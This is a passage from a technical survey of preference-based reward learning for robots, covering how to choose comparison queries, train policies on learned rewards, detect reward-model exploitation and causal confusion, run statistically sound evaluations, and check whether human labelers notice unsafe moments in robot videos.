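*Maximum regret*, a rule that Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed in 2020, focuses on uncertainty about the reward that affects what the robot does. It ignores disagreement between reward functions about speeds that the arm never reaches, for example. The program takes two plausible reward functions, plans the best trajectory for each, and calculates how much reward the robot would lose by following one function's trajectory if the other function were correct. It looks for a pair of functions with a large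 loss and shows the person their two trajectories. Planning is quick for a route on a map, but it takes a lot of computation if every candidate reward function requires training a new policy.

Most of these rules score one pair at a time. Recalculating the scores after every answer can keep the labeler waiting, but taking the 20 highest-scoring pairs at once may produce 20 nearly identical questions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık, 2018) develops methods that select several pairs at once, to keep both the number of labels and the waiting time low. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, tests a simple version that first keeps the most uncertain candidates and then selects a varied subset, so that every candidate is fairly similar to at least one selected pair.

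### Staying close to the current policy

Suppose an arm has learned to carry glasses to a shelf, but the program still stores hours of its early, clumsy attempts. The reward models may disagree most about those attempts, but asking people to compare them would improve scores for behavior the arm no longer produces. *Policy-aligned* selection, which *SENIOR* (2025) lists among existing approaches, avoids this by matching the questions to the current policy, for instance by taking clips only from the robot's latest runs. Collecting all comparisons at the start gave poor results in 2017, which supports the general idea, although that experiment varied when people answered, not how the program chose among stored clips.

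A program can also choose trajectories that are too close to the current policy. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that showed people trajectories from the policy for the current best estimate of the reward, with some random variation. In simulation, the correlation between the learned and true rewards stalled at around 0.6, and answers added little after about eight questions. The robot stayed in one environment, so it could not ask about features missing there.

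The CRED method samples many possible sets of reward weights, keeps a few that differ widely, plans the best trajectory for each, and shows the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. It also searches for a simulated scene that makes the question more informative, for example by moving objects on a table or replacing grass with gravel.

In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per method on each of two tasks. In one task, a robot carried coffee over a table without passing above electronics, and in the other, a delivery robot avoided asphalt roads. The table shows the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards.

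| Method | Table | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Information gain on random trajectories in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Near the best-guess policy | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's leads were all statistically significant except the one over random trajectories on the table task. Participants also found its questions easier, with a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for random trajectories and 5 for the near-policy rule.

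These results don't show that policy-aligned selection is a mistake for neural networks. CRED's reward is a weighted sum of a few features, so what it learns about asphalt on one route applies to every other route. What a neural network learns while the robot is fumbling may not apply once the robot is placing things carefully, so asking about the robot's current behavior matters more.

### Evidence from simulated labelers

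In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested disagreement sampling by training simulated robots with 700 synthetic labels on pairs selected either by disagreement or at random. They averaged five runs of each method and kept the ensemble in both, so the comparison isolates the choice of pairs. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement made performance worse. They described the rule as a crude approximation and suggested choosing pairs by the expected value of the information instead.

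A program supplied the answers, so the harm can't have come from people struggling to judge close pairs. The selected pairs may have been too similar to one another, or the models may have disagreed most about unusual behavior that didn't matter for the task. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Lee and colleagues got better results with PEBBLE, a newer training method, on a simulated four-legged robot. Over ten runs per rule, the two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, both did better than random selection. Choosing pairs only for variety did no better than random and took longer to compute. A synthetic labeler that could declare ties did so more often on the pairs the uncertainty rules selected. But this program recognized ties perfectly and without effort, whereas a person might guess or get tired, so the test leaves out the main drawback of asking hard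 questions.

That comparison also covers only one robot, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design choices vary by task. They found little benefit from asking more questions early or late instead of spreading them evenly. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted disagreement sampling because it had reliably produced the best policies among the rules in B-Pref. *LEMUR* (2026), which introduces a method for learning from several people with conflicting goals, found that clip length mattered more than query selection in tests with synthetic labelers.

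For neural networks trained on hundreds of answers, choosing pairs by a rule sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. A team that already has a working system should compare its rule with random choice before relying on it.

### Pairs that people can answer

People have trouble comparing clips that are nearly equal, and such pairs become more common as the robot improves. A rule that selects pairs with uncertain predicted answers will tend to select these. Selecting pairs by information gain reduces the problem without a separate penalty for difficulty, because information gain already subtracts the person's expected uncertainty about the answer.

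Bıyık's team compared information gain with volume removal in simulations with 100 randomly chosen reward functions, and information gain learned faster in all four environments. Simulated users also made fewer mistakes on questions chosen by information gain, particularly early ones, though only slightly fewer than on randomly selected questions. The researchers recruited 15 people for simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 for a task in which a real Fetch robot reached around obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. After the driving and tossing tasks, participants preferred the final trajectory from information gain (p < 0.05).

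The subtraction works only if the program has a realistic model of human error. If it assumes people can detect tiny differences in speed, it will keep asking about them. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also let people answer "about equal", and their model included the smallest difference people can perceive. In simulation, this reduced wrong answers for both rules. A program can also favor pairs that differ mainly in one feature, so a person doesn't have to weigh several differences at once. For robot arms, *SENIOR* similarly chooses clips with clearly different motion.

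A selection rule can also indicate when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example to account for the person's time. If the result is negative for even the best remaining question, the program should stop. Looking further ahead can't change this decision, because information from later answers overlaps with what the program has already learned. In the worked example, pair A would be worth asking about with a penalty of 0.2 bits but not with one of 0.4. Setting the penalty is difficult because it requires deciding how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

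### Telling people what to look for

A program can make a pair easier to compare by explaining why it is asking about it. This is especially useful when a person has demonstrated the task but neglected part of it. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to the robot's distance from people. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines demonstrations with comparisons, which reduces the number of questions needed when the demonstrations are reliable. When they aren't, the program starts with a confident but wrong estimate of how much the neglected feature matters, and the first few questions only correct that estimate.

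In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the starting point taken from demonstrations. Their program keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features the person handled well, discards what they implied about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Selecting pairs by information gain then leads to pairs that differ in the neglected features. The program can also tell the person to focus on those features. In simulation, the corrected starting point improved the reward of the chosen trajectories by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with using the demonstrations unchanged.

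Twelve people then tried the method on a simulated coffee task, with and without each of the two changes. Both changes had very large effects on how well the program recovered the reward after ten questions. Partial eta squared, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the variation a change accounts for after setting aside the other effects, was 0.92 for the corrected starting point and 0.87 for the explanations. The two changes also reinforced each other. Explanations made the questions easier to answer (0.58) and reduced the overall workload (0.60).

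These effects are probably larger than a team would see in practice, because everyone had the same assigned goals and the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features. Errors in that list can make the starting point worse, because the program discards something it had learned correctly.

Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, the explained questions helped at first, but performance later declined. If people judge only the distance from a person, their answers don't show how to weigh it against the distance from the laptop. One participant said they weren't sure how much to prioritize the feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instruction as the program learns, but they haven't tested this.

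### Questions that show progress

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, note that questions that are informative to a robot often seem arbitrary and misleading to people. For example, a robot may know where each dish goes, yet keep showing options that suggest it doesn't. They propose choosing questions that also reveal what the robot has learned. In simulations, online surveys and in-person studies, robots using this approach learned as quickly as those using existing methods.

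Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, explain why information gain can create this impression. It favors options that the current reward estimate scores equally. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program can do this by showing trajectories that differ widely but all have an estimated reward near zero. As the estimate gets closer to what the person wants, these options become mediocre by the person's standards too.

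An alternative called CMA-ES-IG builds on CMA-ES, a search method that samples trajectories from a region of possible behavior, has a person rank them and moves the region toward the favorites. With CMA-ES, the samples improve but may look almost the same. CMA-ES-IG draws many samples, groups similar ones and shows the center of each group, so the options differ visibly but still come from the promising region.

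Fourteen people used CMA-ES-IG, plain CMA-ES and information gain to teach a real robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions. They ranked three trajectories at a time. After each set of tasks, they also ranked the three methods, and CMA-ES-IG ranked well above the other two. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' g, was 1.75 over information gain and 1.26 over CMA-ES. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and values around 0.8 usually count as large.

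The differences on more specific questions were smaller. CMA-ES-IG seemed more adaptive to participants than information gain did (g = 0.41) and easier to use than CMA-ES (g = 0.56), but not significantly easier to use than information gain. With only 14 participants, all these effect sizes are uncertain.

The study shows only which method people liked. Dennler and colleagues used a separate simulation, with 100 users and 30 rounds of ranking, to measure how accurately each method learned preferences. The table shows the average match between the estimated and true weights over the session, where 1 is a perfect match.

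| Features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The real robots' movements had four or six features, a range in which information gain was more accurate in simulation. People may therefore prefer a method that learns slightly less precisely if they can see the robot improving. Using such a method may be worthwhile for a home robot, because a user who sees no progress may stop answering. Computing time also matters when a person is waiting. With 32 features, information gain took about 6.3 seconds to choose each question, while CMA-ES-IG took 5 milliseconds.

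### Which rule to use

The best rule for choosing pairs depends mainly on whether the reward has a few known features or comes from a neural network. The limits below are rough because few studies compare the rules on the same robot.

| Situation | Rule to try first |
|---|---|
| Up to about 8 features, 10 to 30 questions | Information gain, with an "about equal" answer |
| 16 or more features, with the user present | CMA-ES-IG |
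| Demonstrations that neglected some features | Information gain with a corrected starting point, and explanations for the first few questions |
| A mobile robot or arm whose paths a program can plan quickly | CRED or maximum regret |
| A neural network and hundreds of answers, in simulation | Disagreement among recent clips, selected in varied batches |
| A neural network and a small set of real recordings | Random pairs from similar stages of the task, then disagreement |

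When the reward model is a neural network, the labeling budget affects when to start choosing pairs by disagreement. Three networks trained on 30 answers may disagree about almost every pair, so their variance is a poor guide to which question is best. Starting with random pairs is safer. Once the reward model predicts new answers clearly better than chance, the team can switch to pairs the networks disagree about and check whether the model learns faster than with random pairs.

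Recording new behavior on a real robot takes time and may be unsafe, so the program usually has to choose pairs from existing recordings. There may still be plenty of pairs, since 100 recordings make 4,950. But if every recording shows the arm approaching from the left, no selection rule can find a useful question about approaching from the right. Recording a few different attempts will then help more than refining the rule.

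A team should choose some pairs at random, perhaps one in five, whichever rule it uses to select the rest. Random pairs let people point out problems that every reward model has missed. They also provide a fair test set, because the selected pairs are unusually difficult and would make the reward model look less accurate than it is on ordinary behavior.

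## Training the robot on the learned reward and testing the result

The robot practices on a reward model whose scores change each time people answer more questions. For example, if an early reward model gives high scores to any glass near the shelf, the arm may learn to shove glasses against the shelf's edge. If the next batch of answers lowers the score for that movement, the policy has to unlearn it.

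### Practicing while the reward changes

Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with an *on-policy* algorithm, which improves the policy using only its latest runs and then discards them. The scores for those runs therefore always come from a recent reward model. They also gave the policy a small bonus for varying its actions, because their algorithm can explore too little when the reward is changing.

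Discarding runs wastes experience. An *off-policy* algorithm keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, so the robot needs much less practice. But each step is stored with the reward it received at the time. If the early reward model gave a shove 0.8 and the current one gives a similar shove −0.3, the policy trains on contradictory rewards for nearly the same movement.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) fixed this by rescoring the entire buffer after each update to the reward model. This only requires running the stored steps through the updated model, so the robot doesn't have to repeat them.

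PEBBLE also has the robot explore before people compare any clips. During this phase, the reward depends on how far the robot's current state is from similar states in the buffer, so unfamiliar states earn more reward. The first clips people see therefore show a range of movements instead of random twitching, which is hard to judge.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer on-policy algorithm and given the same number of labels, did worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, rescoring greatly improved performance, and the exploration phase improved it further. The researchers also taught the Hopper to backflip with 50 of their own answers, compared with about 900 in 2017, but the evidence is again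 a video.

### Spreading the labels over training

In the 2017 robotics experiments, the rate of new questions after T time steps of training was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

In runs with 700 comparisons, people answered a quarter of them (175) before training began. The rate of new comparisons then fell to half its starting value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. This schedule provides a usable reward model early and saves some comparisons for behavior that appears later.

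For video games, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model before the policy started learning from it, because a policy can get permanently stuck in bad behavior if its first rewards are meaningless. They kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would have enough influence. The exact schedule may not matter much, judging by the B-Pref tests.

### What changes on a real robot

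Practice is cheap in simulation. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on a video game cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. On a physical robot, practice costs more than labels. A real Hopper, for example, would need somebody to pick it up after every fall during the backflip's 70 hours of practice.

Physical trials can take a lot of work. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators to test eight AI systems on four kinds of robot. For safety, they stopped testing one policy after a single attempt at a drawer task and another after nine attempts at a microwave task. These policies had finished training, and one that is still exploring would probably be more dangerous. PEBBLE's exploration phase would be especially risky near glasses because it rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar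 states, which could include breaking a glass.

Teams therefore often train on existing recordings of demonstrations or of attempts by an earlier policy. They ask people to compare the recordings, then train the new policy on a computer before running it on the robot. Torne and colleagues trained their arm this way, using recorded attempts. Rescoring is especially useful here because it lets teams get more use out of recordings that took a lot of work to make.

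A team that can run several sessions can alternate between recording and labeling. For example, it might record 30 attempts by the new policy, have people compare them and retrain before the next session. Collecting all the comparisons once and never asking people about the new policy's behavior takes fewer resources, but it carries a serious risk.

### When all the labels come early

Collecting every comparison at the start sometimes led the 2017 Pong agent to rally endlessly without scoring. A program judged the comparisons in that experiment, so human error did not cause this.

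The reward model had captured only part of the goal. An untrained agent presumably misses often and rarely scores, so its clips provide much more information about missing than about scoring. The policy then maximized this incomplete reward.

This is an example of *exploitation of the reward model*, in which the policy finds behavior that the model scores highly but a person would object to. Reward models always contain some errors, and a policy that searches for high scores tends to find the errors that raise its score. If people keep labeling, the endless rally eventually appears in a clip. Anyone comparing it with a winning shot will prefer the shot, and the next reward model can learn from that answer, but more labels can't correct bad behavior that people also mistake for good.

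Policies exploit hand-written rewards too. In the PEBBLE experiments, a two-legged Walker trained on its standard reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. A researcher taught it to use both legs by answering 200 comparisons.

### Reward models that rely on irrelevant features

A reward model can predict people's choices for the wrong reason. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a synthetic labeler compared every pair among 324 recorded runs, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from separate runs, then trained policies on its scores.

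| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the recordings, higher speeds were correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. The feeding arm moved the spoon toward the person's mouth and sometimes kept going until the spoon was behind their head. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, and the model had learned to reward moving further in that direction instead of getting closer to the mouth.

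The policies trained on the learned reward did poorly because that reward was wrong, not because they were badly trained. On every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. For feeding, the scores were 277 and 124.

The high test accuracy is misleading because the test pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for each unit of speed, and the recorded arms move at 0 to 2 units. The bonus in those recordings is at most 0.2 points, so it rarely changes which run scores higher. But an arm that spins at 50 units earns a bonus of 5 points, which can outweigh the rest of the reward. These numbers are invented, but the reaching arm failed this way, at speeds the recordings didn't contain.

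Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between reward models. In experiments with label errors, a model that was 99.5 percent accurate on held-out pairs led to worse behavior than one that was 98.5 percent accurate and trained on less data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6 to 60 percent on feeding, but only from 4 to 10 percent on reaching and from 0 to 1 percent on scratching.

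Changing the reward model's inputs made a bigger difference on some tasks. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a measurement the model needs. Leaving out relevant measurements was worse. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time when the model's input included what happened to the food, and 4 percent when it didn't. Without that information, the arm brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

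Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for straying from the recorded behavior. This made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. They suggest collecting new comparisons during training but explored this only briefly. Their results are therefore strong evidence about one-off labeling but weaker evidence about systems that keep collecting comparisons.

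More recent work has tried to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colors of two cubes, a standard reward model's accuracy on the picking task fell from 98 to 54 percent, even without camera images. Increasing comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task helped standard models only slightly, whereas a model that also learned from stated reasons kept improving. Policies trained on the rewards showed a similar pattern.

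*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes letting people correct the scene as well as the robot. For example, if a laptop always sits on the left of the table, a robot that stays on the right could be avoiding either the laptop or the left side. Moving the laptop separates the two explanations. The method, FERRET, learned features that an earlier method could not learn without such edits. Some versions applied what they learned too broadly. The researchers have not yet studied how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

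### Learning from clips but rewarding single steps

Even without irrelevant features, a reward model may score individual steps badly, because comparisons only constrain a clip's total score. But most training algorithms use each step's score separately.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid this by using scores for whole clips in both stages. Their program first fits an advantage function, which scores each action against the alternatives, so that its total over a clip predicts people's choices. Each recorded clip then gets a weight:

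w = exp(A / λ)

Here A is the clip's total advantage, and λ controls how strongly the program favors the best clips. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with each action given its clip's weight. Imitation gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the learned reward by trying something entirely new, but it also makes the policy less likely to discover better behavior than the recordings contain.

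To set λ, the program calculates how many clips effectively contribute to training:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Suppose four clips have total advantages of 2, 1, 0 and −1. With λ = 1, their weights are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, and the effective number of clips is 2.1. With λ = 2, the weights are closer together and the effective number is 3.1. Taranovic and colleagues chose λ so that the effective number was 10 percent of the clips for arm tasks and 30 percent for walking and running. A small dataset needs a higher percentage, because otherwise the policy learns from only a few clips.

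Researchers compared weighting by clip with weighting by step on ten simulated arm tasks. With 500 comparisons, the average success rate was 78 percent with weighting by clip and 63 or 67 percent with weighting by step, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, the rates were 51 or 52 percent by clip and 40 or 44 percent by step. Weighting by step fell further behind as clips got longer, up to about 16 steps.

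PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight, even if an arm grasps a glass perfectly and then drops it. This suited the recordings, which came from four policies of different skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that weighting each step separately would probably work better when quality changes within a clip.

### Learning a policy without a reward model

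Some methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to people's choices. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that people choose by regret. It uses the fact that, for the best policy under a reward that also includes a bonus for varied actions, the logarithm of an action's probability reflects its advantage. CPL can therefore replace the clip scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities. In its basic form,

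P(A preferred to B) = σ(α × [log π(A) − log π(B)])

where log π(A) is the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in clip A, α is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Training makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected ones. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) takes another route. It learns the long-term value of each action and derives the rewards from those values, so it needs no separate reward network.

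Taranovic and colleagues compared these methods with PAWS on the ten arm tasks. The table shows average success.

| Method | What it learns from the comparisons | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all clips | Nothing | 46% | 57% |
| IPL | Action values | 46% | 60% |
| CPL | The policy itself | 43% | 68% |
| P-IQL | Advantage of each step | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer | Rewards that depend on the clip's history | 50% | 74% |
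| PAWS | Advantage of whole clips | 52% | 78% |

With 50 comparisons, CPL and IPL did no better than imitating every clip. With 500, CPL clearly beat imitation and did slightly better than PAWS at pressing a button and opening a drawer. DPPO reached only 9 percent on one task and 1 percent on another, but it relies on a large set of unlabeled recordings, which it didn't have in this test.

All these figures come from training with synthetic labels and cover the best stretch of each run, so the absolute numbers are somewhat optimistic. In a smaller test, ten people each answered 50 comparisons on two tasks. The best version of PAWS opened a door in 86 percent of attempts, compared with 76 for IPL, 74 for plain imitation and 56 for CPL. On the button-pressing task, it succeeded in 57 percent of attempts and Preference Transformer in 55 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

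A team with a fixed set of labeled recordings might try CPL because it has fewer parts to tune. The policy never trains against a reward model, so it can't exploit one, but it can still learn an irrelevant feature from the comparisons. A reward model is more useful if the robot will keep practicing, because the model can score new attempts that nobody has labeled.

### Testing the finished policy

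Held-out accuracy only indicates whether the reward model predicts people's choices about behavior similar to what was recorded. A team therefore needs three kinds of evidence to test what the final policy does.

1. *Fresh comparisons.* Record the final policy and pair its clips with clips from a trusted reference, such as demonstrations. Ask people to compare 100 pairs without telling them which is which, and check the reward model's predictions on these pairs. If the model favors the new policy while people favor the reference, the policy is probably exploiting the model.
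2. *An outcome measure not used in training.* For the arm that puts away glasses, this could be whether all three end up upright on the shelf, along with the highest force on the gripper. Write down the definition of success before the first trial.
3. *Blind pairwise trials of whole runs.* Run the new and old policies one after the other from matching starting positions, and have somebody who doesn't know which is which choose the better run.

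If the team uses the fresh comparisons to improve the reward model, it needs new comparisons for the next test. It should also choose which version of the policy to test before the final trials begin, because otherwise it may pick one that did well only by chance.

A success rate alone can hide how a policy fails. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a policy got a laptop almost closed in 24 of 25 trials but fully closed it in only 7. Another policy began lowering the lid in every trial, but in 24 of them it didn't get halfway. Recording progress as well as success shows that the two policies need different fixes. The researchers counted a trial as a failure with no progress if the operator had to stop it to prevent damage. This is sensible because leaving such trials out would make a dangerous policy look better.

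*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for blind trials that a single lab can copy. A server picks two policies and hides their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies, restoring the scene between runs. The evaluator then scores each run's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the better run and explains the choice.

For RoboArena, seven institutions made 612 blind comparisons between pairs of policies, drawn from a set of seven. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the blind comparisons matched the ranking from all the runs more closely than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favored RoboArena because the runs used the same tasks and scenes as the comparisons. But the result suggests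 that a policy's rank on a few fixed tasks may not hold in other settings.

Evaluators often gave two runs the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster or more confidently. Atreya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences. A preference alone doesn't show whether either robot is good enough. In Nguyen and colleagues' 5,699 blind comparisons, one policy ranked highest among five robot-control models in all six task categories but completed only 6 to 13 percent of tasks.

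### How many trials are enough

Suppose the new policy puts away all the glasses in 16 of 20 trials and the old one does so in 12 of 20. The success rates are 80 and 60 percent, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = √0.02 = 0.141

The 95 percent confidence interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.141 = −0.08 to 0.48

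The new policy could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points worse to 48 points better. This formula is only approximate for small samples, but Newcombe's method, which works better for them, gives a similar interval of −8 to +44.

More trials narrow the interval slowly. If the success rates stayed at 80 and 60 percent, the simple formula would give:

| Trials per policy | 95% interval for the difference |
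|---|---|
| 20 | −8 to +48 points |
| 40 | 0 to +40 points |
| 80 | +6 to +34 points |
| 200 | +11 to +29 points |

If two policies have true success rates of 80 and 60 percent, a team needs about 80 trials per policy for an 80 percent chance that the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. At five minutes per trial, including the reset, the 160 trials would take more than 13 hours.

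Matching the starting positions helps because the team can look only at layouts where one policy succeeded and the other failed. But 20 trials per policy are still too few. In the best case, the new policy succeeds on every layout where the old one did and on four others. If the policies were equally good, all four layouts where their results differed would favor the same policy by chance one time in eight.

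Blind preference comparisons can reveal a difference between policies sooner than success rates can, because evaluators can also prefer one success or one failure over another. If evaluators prefer the new policy in 15 of 20 pairs, the chance of a split at least that uneven between equally good policies is about 4 percent. But they may prefer it because it moves more smoothly, so the result doesn't show that the new policy succeeds more often.

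These calculations compare two particular policies. To show that one training method is better than another, a team has to train several times with each. Repeating the training is especially important for learned rewards, because Christiano and colleagues found that training on them tended to be less stable and to vary more between runs than training on the true reward.

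## Whether people notice unsafe moments within a clip

Twenty test runs without a broken glass don't show that a robot is safe. A robot that breaks a glass in 14 percent of its runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 runs without an accident, because 0.86²⁰ = 0.05. Ruling out an accident rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 clean runs. Few teams can do that many on a real robot, so they depend partly on labelers to catch unsafe behavior during training.

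A hazard can fail to affect the labelers' answers for four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No clip shows the hazard | The arm rarely knocks a glass over, and no labeler gets a clip of it | Simulated hazards |
| The video can't show it | The gripper squeezes a glass almost hard enough to crack it | A force sensor |
| The labeler overlooks it | A glass taps the shelf while the labeler is watching the arm | Marked frames, practice |
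| Something else outweighs it | The labeler sees the tap but picks that clip because the arm was faster | A separate safety question |

### Hazards that no clip shows

Suppose a team shows people 700 random pairs, the number used for each robotics task in 2017. That makes 1,400 clips. If one clip in a thousand contains a certain hazard, the chance that none of the 1,400 does is

0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ = 0.25

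If people notice only half of the hazards they are shown, the chance that nobody notices one is

0.9995¹⁴⁰⁰ = 0.50

Even when the hazard appears, labelers will see it only once or twice, so the reward model has one or two answers to learn from. A formula that allows for careless answers may treat a single surprising choice as a mistake.

Common accidents don't have this problem. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran GR00T N1.5, an AI model that controls robots, on six simulated kitchen tasks. Two people split the 15-second videos between them and looked for drops and collisions. They found at least one in 83 of 520 runs, or 16 percent. A 1.5-second clip cut at random from a 15-second run has roughly a one in ten chance of including a given moment, so about 1.6 percent of clips would show the accident, or about 22 out of 1,400.

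As in the example above, an accident that happens in one run out of a hundred appears in about one clip out of a thousand. Showing whole runs doesn't help if viewing time is the limit, because 140 whole runs last as long as 1,400 clips and contain the same 1.4 accidents on average. A clip can also end just before the accident, as with the car heading for the wall.

### Hazards that video can't show

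Viewers can't see torque in a clip, so Christiano and colleagues stopped penalizing it in their 2017 robotics tasks. Contact force and power use are also hidden. A gripper that holds a glass gently can look identical to one that nearly cracks it.

People can sometimes estimate force from what it does to an object. *Visualisation ergonomics and robotic surgery* describes a test in which 25 surgeons judged artificial membranes by sight alone. One task was to say which quarter of a membrane contained a metal clip, and 67 percent of the expert surgeons got it right, compared with 37 percent of the others. Experience seems to help, but a glass does not visibly bend under pressure as a membrane does.

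Very light contact is also hard to judge. Kim and colleagues started with 600 runs and set aside 80 that annotators had flagged for review. In some of these, the robot had barely touched something, or an object had fallen from just above a surface. Others showed several unsafe events at once or a hazard that didn't fit the categories. Depending on how many of the 80 were unsafe, the share of unsafe runs could be from 14 to 27 percent.

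Recorded measurements are also incomplete. Kim and colleagues compared people's safety verdicts with verdicts computed from the simulator's record of each run, and the two often disagreed. Some collisions were obvious on video but not in the recorded movements, so a team can't simply replace human viewers with simulator records.

### Hazards that people overlook

*FARPLS* is the most detailed study of what labelers overlook in robot videos. In its first part, 12 people each compared 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm moved a can from a table to a bin. They then watched a recording of their session and explained their thinking. One participant had not noticed a can bumping the table. Others said they knew too little about robots to judge details such as power use, and several found it hard to stay focused.

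The researchers built a labeling tool to address these problems. Buttons under each video jump to any collisions, the moments when the arm picks up and releases the can, and the can's highest point. A chart shows how the most unusual measurement of each run compares with other runs. The tool also presents varied pairs first. It encourages labelers who answer repeated pairs consistently and suggests a break to those who don't.

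Forty-two people judged 105 pairs each. Half of the people used the tool, and the other half watched ordinary side-by-side videos. People with the tool gave the same answer to 89 percent of repeated pairs, compared with 79 percent for the others (p < 0.01). If random mistakes between two options caused all the inconsistency, the error rates would be about 6 and 12 percent. Labeling took longer with the tool, at 31 minutes on average compared with 22.5 minutes without it.

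After the session, the researchers asked the 21 people who had used ordinary videos which features of the robot's behavior they had noticed.

| Feature | People who overlooked it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Power use | 18 |
| Contact force | 14 |
| Angle between gripper and can | 8 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Smoothness of speed | 7 |
| Grasp position | 7 |
| Path length | 6 |
| Time taken | 6 |
| Distance from the table and its edges | 2 |
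| Smoothness of path | 2 |
| Collisions | 0 |

The two features that people overlooked most are the ones that video can't show. The zero for collisions means that everyone took collisions into account, but they may not have seen every collision. The participant who missed the can bumping the table could still have cared about collisions.

People with the tool reported noticing all 11 features, as expected, since the tool was designed around them. The two groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they might have overlooked important details (3.9 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale), and their confidence in their labels didn't differ significantly. Asking labelers whether they missed anything is therefore a poor way to check whether they did.

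The study used only 30 runs, so each person saw each run about seven times, and the robot completed the task in every run. The tool changed several things at once, so the results don't show whether the marked frames, the order of the pairs or the messages made people more consistent. The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the answers, and people can give consistent answers that are wrong.

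### How often people miss them

Hardly anyone has measured how often people spot a collision, a near miss or excess force in a robot video. The annotations in *SafeCasa* don't provide a miss rate, because only one person checked each run.

A simulator could supply the correct answers for testing whether people notice unsafe moments. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated tasks that contain hazards. In one task, a robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. A program checks each run for violations using the objects' exact positions and the contacts between them. It counts a contact only if the force exceeds 0.1 newtons and lasts for several frames. Researchers could show people videos of these runs and compare their answers with the program's to measure how often people miss a violation, at least for the hazards that the program checks.

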